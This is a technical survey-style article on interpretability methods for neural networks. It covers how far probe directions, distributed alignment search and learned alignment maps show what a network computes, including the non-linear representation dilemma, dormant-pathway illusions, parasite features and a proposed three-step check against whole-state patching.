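In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) argues for choosing the weakest edit. The experiments use six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. Linear probes could read the target property almost perfectly from the earliest point tested, with AUROCs of at least 0.990. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, the effect of adding the probe's direction to the state was indistinguishable from that of adding random directions.

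Xun gives several reasons for using nothing stronger than a push along the direction that a probe reads. This edit is the most direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading a property is also good for writing it. The same rule applies to every model and training stage, whereas a trained edit would have to be refitted each time, and differences in the fit could be mistaken for differences between the models. Researchers who claim that a property can be read usually express the claim as a probe direction, so this edit tests the claim as they state it.

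Xun reports that larger pushes along the same direction didn't help either, in response to the objection that a stronger edit might have shown an effect. Xun also limits the claim to this kind of control while the model runs, which excludes trained edits and changes to the weights.

That answer addresses the strength of the push but not its direction. A probe's direction is the shortest way to change the probe's output, but it needn't be a good way to change the network's output. In the example used for LEACE, the best linear classifier uses $2x_1 - x_2$, while the class means differ only along $x_1$. A null result for the classifier's direction therefore doesn't rule out steering at the same layer, even with a simple difference-in-means vector. Xun also reports effects averaged over many inputs. In the kernel example, any fixed vector that helps the state at 0.5 moves the state at −0.5 away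 from its nearest target, so the average could be close to zero even though both states are easy to steer. For the three largest models, the largest average effect found anywhere in the study was also no bigger than the measurement noise.

But a success with a stronger edit is harder to explain. When a fixed vector changes the behaviour, the auditor has one displacement to account for. If only a trained edit works, it may have learned to produce the output through a direction unrelated to the concept, as the learned strengths did with random directions. It therefore makes sense to start with the weakest edit, provided that the auditor responds to a failure by trying a stronger one rather than concluding that nothing is there. The stronger edit then needs a control from its own class, such as the same learned strength along a random direction, and only the margin over that control is evidence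 about the concept.

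## Learned alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Even random directions can steer a model well when their strength is learned, so a trained edit's success may have little to do with the concept behind it. The same doubt applies to edits that test explanations, because researchers usually train part of those edits too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the trained part is flexible enough, the test can succeed for every explanation.

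### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It treats both as systems of variables computed in order. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a separate part of the network's state, and changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part.

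A small task called hierarchical equality shows how researchers test this. The input consists of four vectors of four numbers each. The answer is yes if both pairs contain equal vectors or if neither pair does, and no otherwise. Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units to do this with over 99% accuracy, and compared three algorithms it might be using:

- "Both equalities" works out whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is equal, then compares the two results.
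- "Left equality" stores only the result for the first pair and does the rest in one step.
- "First argument" stores the first vector itself and does everything else in one step.

To test "left equality", take a base input (A, A, B, C) and a source input (D, E, F, F), where each letter is a different vector. The first pair is equal in the base and unequal in the source. The algorithm answers no for both inputs. If we run it on the base but replace its stored left-equality result with the one from the source, both pairs count as unequal and the answer becomes yes. An interchange intervention makes the same replacement in the network, which should then also answer yes.

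### Distributed alignment search

The part of the state that stores the result is rarely a neat group of neurons. An alignment map $\phi$ therefore re-expresses the state in new coordinates, some of which are assigned to the variable. The intervention takes those coordinates from the source state $s$ and the others from the base state $b$, then converts the mixture back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(s)_{\text{variable}},\; \phi(b)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

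If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the familiar subspace swap $b + R^\top(Rs - Rb)$.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find the map. DAS fixes the number of coordinates for each variable, freezes the network, and trains $\phi$ by gradient descent so that the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on held-out inputs for which the two outputs match. For the hierarchical equality task, Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 more. Random guessing on this task gives an IIA of 50%.

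DAS trains only on the final output and uses a high IIA as evidence that the chosen coordinates contain the variable, without checking this directly.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be a rotation. It only has to be invertible. Sutter and colleagues proved that some invertible map then gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

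- The set of possible inputs is countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts but not of vectors of real numbers, so hierarchical equality is strictly outside the theorem.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer. The paper proves that this holds with probability one for transformers with random real-valued weights.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state from which the later layers produce it as the clear favourite.
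- The network has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof's idea is easiest to see with one variable and a two-coordinate state. Suppose the inputs are numbered and $\phi$ sends the state for input $i$ to the code $(i, i)$, whose first coordinate is assigned to the variable. A swap with base $i$ and source $j$ produces the code $(j, i)$.

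If $i$ and $j$ differ, no input has this code, so we can choose which state $\phi^{-1}$ sends it to. The code identifies both inputs, which determine the algorithm's answer. We pick any unused state from which the network gives that answer. Such a state always remains because a small change to a suitable state doesn't change the answer, so there are uncountably many suitable states but only countably many codes. If $i$ and $j$ are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the network's own answer is correct by the last assumption.

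The full proof builds, layer by layer, a map under which each coordinate alone identifies the input. In each case, the map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep inputs distinct and turn states into answers, which it would do equally well for any other algorithm. As with the edit that looks up the French name of a capital and inserts it, the edit itself produces the effect.

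The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that gradient descent will find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how trained maps behave.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

They compared three kinds of map. The first is the identity map, with a greedy search assigning individual neurons to variables. The second is a rotation, as in standard DAS. The third is a reversible residual network (RevNet), which splits the state into two halves and repeatedly adds a trained function of one half to the other. Subtraction undoes each step, so the map is invertible however complicated the functions are.

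In the hierarchical equality network, IIA for "both equalities" and "left equality" was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones with rotations, but almost perfect in every layer with a RevNet. A researcher who tried only rotations might conclude that the network computes the equalities early and no longer stores them separately by the third layer.

The RevNet also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached higher IIA. High IIA is possible on a random network even though it can't solve the task and so violates the theorem's last assumption. In the construction above, that assumption matters only when the base and source are the same input, which almost never happens in a test set.

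"First argument" was an exception, with an IIA of about 50% for all three maps. The RevNet seems to have lacked the capacity for this algorithm. It could fit over 99% of the training swaps when there were 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The algorithm depends on the exact first vector, and many of the network's states with different first vectors were very close together. In the third layer, the closest states with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for states with different answers. A trained map needs a difference large enough to use, even though any difference between states is enough for the theorem.

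The same thing happened in language models. In indirect object identification, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores which of the two names appears again and answers with the other. Sutter and colleagues swapped half the coordinates of the middle layer's state in Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned the task. With a RevNet as the alignment map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly, but it matched the trained versions of the two smallest models less well.

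They also measured IIA throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA from the start. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. The IIA of a rotation roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end. These results varied somewhat between training runs. In one of five repetitions, the model learned the task but the RevNet did not produce a good match.

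In the most informative experiment, the correct algorithm was known. The task combines three equality tests, $p$, $q$ and $r$, and two algorithms solve it:

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad q \wedge (p \vee r)$$

The first stores the two values in brackets, while the second stores $q$ and $p \vee r$. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's. With rotations, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly at that layer. The wrong algorithm had an IIA of about 75% for the first network and 65% for the second. With RevNets, both algorithms matched both networks almost perfectly, so the test no longer showed which algorithm's variables a network had been trained to store.

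### Several algorithms in one small network

A network can match several algorithms even without a learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms. The first computes "A or B" and "not both", then combines them with AND. The second computes "B without A" and "A without B", then combines them with OR. The network was small enough for them to check every way of assigning groups of neurons to these intermediate results.

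They found 159 assignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that can compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

The problem grew as the hidden layers widened from two units to five, with the median number of perfect assignments rising from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one such assignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off at about four gates.

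XOR is an unusually weak test because two binary inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added. A richer task could rule out more explanations. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so a larger network doesn't solve the problem by itself.

Méloux and colleagues point out that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation. But an auditor who wants to know what the network computes has to choose between incompatible explanations. For that auditor, a perfect IIA for one algorithm is weak evidence until the competing algorithms have failed the same test.

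### Features that a rotation may miss

The obvious response is to allow only rotations as alignment maps, but a rotation can miss a variable that the network uses if the network stores it nonlinearly.

The best-known candidates in language models are weaker evidence than they seem. Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. No single direction can represent the day, and swapping one coordinate of the circle would often produce a point that doesn't represent any day. But a rotation can line up two coordinates with the plane of the circle, and DAS can then swap both, so *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) counts such features as multidimensional but linear. A rotation would fail only if the angle and the distance from the centre represented different variables.

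Recurrent networks provide a clearer case. Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained small ones to repeat a sequence of symbols, and found that the networks distinguished positions by magnitude instead of direction. A simplified version stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 as the single number 4.72. Every digit is recoverable, but all three lie along the same line, so a linear swap can't copy the middle digit from another number without copying the others too. A nonlinear function can split 4.72 into its digits, replace the 7 with a 3 and recombine them as 4.32.

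In August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable nonlinearly and using it to produce its output. The lack of examples is partly a result of the method, since researchers who search only with rotations won't find any.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives some support to flexible maps. In one part of it, for each variable, participants submit a location in a language model and a featurizer, a function that re-expresses the model's state at that location. The benchmark then edits the variable and measures whether the output changes as expected. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage here because it trains its directions on the model's outputs and a sparse autoencoder doesn't.

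*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition that year on the same benchmark, and reports that methods using nonlinear activation functions or MLPs during training substantially improved how well variables were located. These methods may have found variables that a rotation misses. But RevNets also improved IIA for the wrong algorithm and for random networks, so a higher score on this kind of test isn't evidence of nonlinear storage without a control.

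### Control tasks for learned edits

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts the control tasks from the probing debate to edits. Its benchmark has 29 tasks on English grammar, such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with the subject. All the methods it compares make a swap along one direction and differ only in how they choose that direction. DAS trains the direction on the model's outputs, while linear probing and difference in means don't use the outputs.

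They measured the effect of a swap by the log odds-ratio

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

where $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the correct next words for the base and source, and $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. If a swap changes the probabilities of "is" and "are" from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the result is $\log 81$, or about 4.4.

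In the control tasks, the researchers kept the inputs but replaced the correct words with arbitrary ones. For gender agreement, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". The margin in the table is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. (Arora and colleagues call it selectivity, by analogy with probes.)

| Pythia model | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, margin | Probe, margin |
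|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

On the largest model, DAS had almost three times the effect of the probe, but a smaller margin than both the probe and difference in means, whose margin was 2.85. DAS had also found effects in a newly initialised model.

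DAS must have done so well on the control tasks because it was trained on the outputs, which let it search for a direction that both separates the inputs and promotes "dog" or "give". The function class can't explain the result, since all the methods make the same kind of edit. An auditor therefore has to know how someone chose an edit as well as which function class it came from.

These control tasks are easier than Hewitt and Liang's in one respect. The inputs still divide into masculine and feminine, so the edit only has to connect a real distinction to an unrelated output, rather than memorise an arbitrary label for each word. The lookup table in the theorem could also handle arbitrary labels, so control tasks for flexible maps should randomise both how the inputs are grouped and which output each group gets.

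### New inputs, random networks and simpler maps

The map in the theorem is a lookup table, so a natural remedy is to test on new inputs. In the main experiment on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the RevNet no longer produced a match in the random 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, it still produced a perfect match, and a rotation did reasonably well.

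This is the most encouraging result for flexible maps, but new inputs aren't always enough. In hierarchical equality, the test vectors were new random draws, and the RevNet still reached over 80% on random networks. In the experiment with two known algorithms, the wrong one also matched on held-out inputs. Testing on new names may show that a map relies on something the model learned, but not that the model uses the proposed algorithm. To show that, the auditor also needs to train maps for a rival algorithm and test them on the same new names.

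Subtracting the IIA of a randomly initialised network works only if that baseline is low enough for a trained model to exceed it. With the original split of the names, the RevNet's baseline was 100%, and the two smallest trained models fell below it. With new names, the baseline was low enough to make the comparison informative. Random networks are therefore a better control when the test inputs are difficult.

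One could also report IIA for a series of maps from simple to complex, much as Pareto probing does for probes. For the 410-million-parameter model, this curve distinguishes training stages that an eight-layer RevNet alone would not. But someone still has to decide how much complexity is acceptable, and the probing debate never settled that question. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the rotation because its IIA followed the model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this formally. The rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also match features that a model doesn't use.

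Another option is to limit how much a map can magnify differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that alignments between two causal models aren't unique, and allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Such a limit would stop a map from using differences as small as 0.0003, but it would also hide any variable the network really stores at that scale.

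### Blocks that keep their meaning

In the more recent *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study which changes of coordinates are harmless. They start from a representation whose coordinates are already divided into blocks, one for each concept. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on those blocks exactly when it consists of an invertible function applied to each block separately, optionally followed by a rearrangement of the coordinates, provided one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept.

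Mixing the blocks can destroy the match. Take two binary coordinates, each representing its own concept, and replace the first with a record of whether the two differ:

$$(x_1, x_2) \;\mapsto\; (x_1 \oplus x_2,\; x_2)$$

In the old coordinates, setting the first concept to 0 means writing 0 into $x_1$. In the new ones, it means copying the second coordinate into the first, so the edit depends on the input. The first concept also no longer has its own block, because recovering it takes both coordinates. This resembles the Othello case, where changing how people labelled the discs made a constant edit look input-dependent.

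A transformation outside the permitted class must break at least one abstraction, but it can leave others intact. For example, flipping both $x_1$ and $x_2$ whenever a coordinate from another block is 1 mixes the blocks, but it doesn't affect a concept that depends only on whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

For someone editing a network, the theorem is a reason to swap whole blocks rather than single coordinates within them. In the weekday example, the plane of the circle is meaningful, but the choice of axes within it is arbitrary. In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues translated block edits between autoencoders they had trained independently, and the edits kept approximately the same effects.

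The theorem doesn't show that the blocks are correct, since it assumes them from the start. But it does suggest where flexibility is safe. Suppose a map re-expresses each of two blocks separately, using functions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. Swapping the whole first block and converting back gives

$$\big(\phi_1^{-1}(\phi_1(s_1)),\; \phi_2^{-1}(\phi_2(b_2))\big) = (s_1, b_2)$$

which is the same as swapping the block without any map. However complicated the two functions are, they can't raise the IIA. A RevNet can raise it because it mixes information across blocks.

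The method for finding the blocks is therefore what matters. DAS chooses them by training on the outputs that the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm's answers can get into the map. Zaghw and colleagues point to methods that recover blocks without using those outputs, such as independent subspace analysis, which looks for groups of coordinates that vary independently of each other. A featurizer trained this way could be nonlinear and still have no access to the answers. These methods make their own assumptions about how the data arose, and an auditor would have to check whether those assumptions hold for a language model's activations.

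## How linear edits can mislead

An edit along a single direction can mislead even though it is too simple to store a lookup table. If researchers train the direction to produce the outputs an algorithm predicts, the edit can connect a property that doesn't affect the network's output to one that does. The output then changes as predicted, although the unedited network never makes that connection.

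### A swap at 45 degrees

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first holds the gender of a sentence's subject, −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the later layers never use it. The second holds number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the later layers choose between "is" and "are" by its sign. (This puts numbers on a thought experiment from *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues.)

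The base input is about one man, so its state is (−2, −1). The source is about one woman, with state (2, −1). Copying the source's whole state gives (2, −1), and the verb correctly stays singular.

Now swap only along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which lies at 45 degrees to both axes. The two states differ by (4, 0), and the component of this difference along the direction is (2, 2). The edited state is

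$$(-2,-1) + (2,2) = (0,1)$$

and the verb turns plural. The swap has turned half of the difference in gender into a change in number. With the woman as base and the man as source, it subtracts (2, 2) and gives (0, −3), so the verb stays singular. If both subjects have the same gender, nothing changes. On sentences with singular subjects, the algorithm "use a plural verb if the subject is a woman" therefore has an IIA of 100%, in a network that ignores gender.

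This works with a rotation only if the difference in gender is large enough. If the gender values were −0.5 and 0.5, the same swap would raise the number coordinate only from −1 to −0.5, and the verb would stay singular. An invertible linear map can amplify the difference. For gender $g$ and number $n$, take the map

$$\phi(g, n) = (g,\; n - \lambda g)$$

and swap its first coordinate. Converting back gives the source's gender and a number of $n_b + \lambda(g_s - g_b)$, where $b$ and $s$ stand for base and source. With $\lambda = 4$, a gender difference of 1 is enough to raise the number from −1 to 3.

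Sutter and colleagues prove general versions of both cases. If a property cleanly separates the inputs and varies little enough within each class, a linear map can connect it to any direction that controls the output. A rotation can do this too, but only if the gap between the classes is also large compared with how far the states lie along the controlling direction.

### The dormant-pathway illusion

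*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an earlier version of this problem. The misleading edits it describes combine two directions. A disconnected direction differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, like gender in the example. A dormant direction could change the output but barely varies between the inputs, like number when every subject is singular. A swap along a mixture of the two uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

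MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768 values. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state therefore have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in indirect object identification, a task where the model has to name the right one of two people. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on information about which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this information in the MLP's hidden state and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% would leave no preference on average.

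| What they copied | MLP hidden state | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying one direction of the MLP's state weakened the correct answer considerably, even though copying the whole state slightly strengthened it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can't read made little difference. The residual-stream direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names, so Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's own computation.

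They found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, whether or not the layer takes part in the task. A similar mechanism could explain why editing an MLP layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

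Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They argue that inputs make a state vary along many directions, and there is no reason to expect the later layers to use all of them. A good direction will usually overlap with some of the unused ones, so a test that removes this disconnected part can reject it. (Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is also a co-author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).)

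Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. For an input $x$, its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. The second coordinate is always 0, so the third carries the signal. But removing the disconnected part of the third coordinate's direction leaves only 20% of its effect. The same calculation leaves 40% for $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory.

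These percentages depend on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, both directions keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say that rescaling would make the loss larger. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the illusory direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden coordinates would swap the two directions. They base their argument on real models, where such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

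Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. They had also reported misleading directions for facts, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained on a single pair of facts and never tested on others. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where the test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

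The remaining disagreement is partly about how to describe the same results. In the example with gender and number, a swap along the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ lowers the number coordinate by 2, the same amount that the 45-degree swap raises it. One could say that gender affects the verb through two routes that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of strong effects that cancel almost exactly. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of such cancellation as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". On either description, the difference in gender has no net effect on the verb until someone edits the state.

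### Parasite features

In 2026, Sutter and colleagues described a broader class of misleading edits. A parasite feature links a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that controls the output. They regard the dormant-pathway illusion as a special case.

A linear edit can mislead even when the separating direction isn't disconnected and the controlling direction isn't dormant. Gender, for example, doesn't affect whether a language model chooses "is" or "are", but it isn't disconnected, because the model uses it to choose between "he" and "she". Number isn't dormant, because it varies in ordinary text. The edited state may even be one that the network often reaches from other inputs, so a check for unusual activations could miss the problem. Removing the disconnected part wouldn't help if neither direction is disconnected.

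The important property of the two directions is that they are causally unrelated, which is hard to define inside a network. Sutter and colleagues suggest that directions may be causally unrelated if they represent unrelated concepts, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the network responds to the other.

The maps used to search for parasite features are only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole state, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The edit swaps one of these two coordinates.

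The first task used a deliberately absurd algorithm that chooses a singular verb after a man and a plural verb after a woman, even though every subject is singular. On new sentences in Pythia-1B, the slightly more flexible maps had strong effects in many layers, while rotations had weaker and less consistent effects. In Qwen2-1.5B, a swap at the best layer multiplied the odds of the requested verb form by about 17 with the flexible map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. Ordinary rotations can therefore make the absurd algorithm look partly correct too.

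The second task was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where the hypothesis was much more plausible. The proposed algorithm stores whether the last digits add up to more than nine, so it can carry a one. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Swapping only the carry variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not reliably produce this result, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded at layer 20.

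The flexible map's success at using the carry to change the answer by 10 is weak evidence that it found a variable that rotations miss. Sutter and colleagues also trained the same kind of map to use the carry to change the answer by other amounts, such as 3 or 7, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. Nobody thinks the model has a variable for adding 3 whenever there is a carry, so the map can succeed even when the model has no matching variable.

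They also moved states to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the model's answers. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. Deleting the carry plane lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other parts of the model may have compensated. The model could still store a carry variable in some other form, perhaps nonlinearly.

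### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

In the MLP experiment and the 45-degree example, copying part of a state had an effect that copying the whole state didn't. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Whole-state patching copies the entire state at one place from the source run and involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

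Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. A swap along a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by approximately $(w^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$. Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives

$$\sum_i (w^\top d_i)(d_i^\top \Delta) = w^\top\Delta$$

which is the approximate effect of copying the whole state. This is a first-order result, meaning that it ignores how the gradient changes as the state moves. If one part has more effect than the whole, the remaining parts must together push the output back.

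The table shows how much each swap raises the number coordinate when the base is about one man. One source is about one woman, as before, and the other is about several women, with state (2, 1). The results are exact because the output depends linearly on number.

| Part of the state copied | From one woman | From several women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 0 | 2 |
| Gender coordinate | 0 | 0 |
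| Number coordinate | 0 | 2 |
| Along (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Along (1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Along (2, 1) | 1.6 | 2 |

With several women as the source, the 45-degree swap has one and a half times the effect of swapping the whole state. Its effect is larger only because it leaves out the perpendicular part, which would lower the number by 1. The larger effect doesn't mean that the direction isolates number better, since it mixes gender and number equally.

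Tanyel and Ayvaz also derive the largest effect a single direction can have. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ and is less than 90 degrees, the maximum is

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole state, and the best direction lies halfway between the two vectors. For several women, the angle is 63 degrees and the maximum is 1.62 times the whole effect. At 90 degrees, as with one woman, the whole has no effect but the halfway direction still does. That direction is the 45-degree one.

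### What happens when only the objective changes

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer even after the swap has as much effect as copying the whole source state would. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the consequences in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first edited the final state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the input. They call this the total effect.

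The effect of cross-entropy DAS was significantly larger than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, even though each swap used only one direction. Its median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect across models. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change of state was about 80 degrees. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum of 3.3 times the total effect.

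They then changed only the objective, keeping the edit, the data and the starting directions the same. The new objective penalised the squared difference between each swap's effect and the total effect for that pair of inputs. The swaps' effects were then typically within 3% of the total effect, so most of the excess had come from the original objective.

When Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that differed only in grammatical number, the excess was about as large as before. This suggests that the excess didn't come from a second difference within the original pairs, which could have pushed the output back when the whole state was copied. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, a pair may contrast "senators" with "minister", which changes the word as well as its number.

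Inside the network, the effect of patching the whole state is no longer known in advance, because some information reaches the output by other paths. It was measured at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence part in six models of up to about a billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these combinations, typically by 0.14 times the total effect.

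One example is the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at "cherished" had about a tenth of the total effect on whether the model called the movie great or terrible. A learned direction at the same place had 86% of the total effect. Most of the difference came from attention. How strongly a later position attends to a word depends on that word's state, and the learned direction increased this attention in a way that copying the whole state didn't. When the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, the learned direction's effect fell by 89%. Across all the places they measured, fixing attention removed 58% of the summed excess.

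DAS changed the output at 4,300 places where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total. A researcher who mapped only the learned effects might still conclude that the network uses information at all these places.

The target of the objective also matters inside the network. A direction trained with squared error to match the total effect still had a larger effect than patching the whole state, because most places produce only part of the total. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the measured effect of patching the whole state at the same place, its effect stayed close to that value. They had to measure the whole-state effect first, so the agreement is little evidence that the learned direction represents the right concept. It does show how much the size of a learned effect depends on the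 objective.

### Flexible functions and effect-seeking objectives

An edit's effect can come from a flexible function class or from an objective that rewards large effects. A flexible class includes edits that look up the algorithm's answers, while optimizing for effect selects whichever available edit changes the output most. Restricting the class to one direction prevents the lookup, but the optimization can still select a direction like the one at 45 degrees. This is why DAS differs from the other methods in CausalGym, even though they all share one function class.

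Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined CausalGym's published scores and found that the typical score for DAS was two to three times that of whole-state patching in every model. They also found an error in the released code that swapped the token positions for the base and source inputs, affecting 19 of the 29 tasks. With the error fixed, linear probes and differences in means scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks, so the published scores had understated their performance. DAS, retrained with the corrected code, still scored higher than every other method on all 19.

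DAS's lead over whole-state patching came from having a larger effect at a given place, rather than from finding better places to edit. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark's maps for six models and copied the whole state at the places where DAS worked best, the effect was about the same as at the best places for whole-state patching. After subtracting the scores on CausalGym's control tasks, DAS was typically ahead of whole-state patching only in the two smallest of nine models.

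Some earlier conclusions held. CausalGym had used DAS to trace how Pythia-1B handles words such as "ever", which need an earlier word such as "no". The main path it found agreed with the results of copying the whole state. But DAS also showed an effect at the earlier word in layers where copying the whole state did almost nothing.

Accuracy can hide these differences. A swap with just enough effect to change the answer usually counts the same towards IIA as one with a much larger effect than swapping the whole state. At the final state, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 cases, and in 317 of these both methods were right on every test pair.

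### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting learned effects in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Also measure what that place adds when copied together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use whichever effect is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose.
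3. If the learned edit has an effect but the reference doesn't, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned edit with attention fixed, to see how much of its effect depends on changes in attention. The whole check requires at most five model runs per pair of inputs and no gradients, so it takes little compute compared with training the edit.

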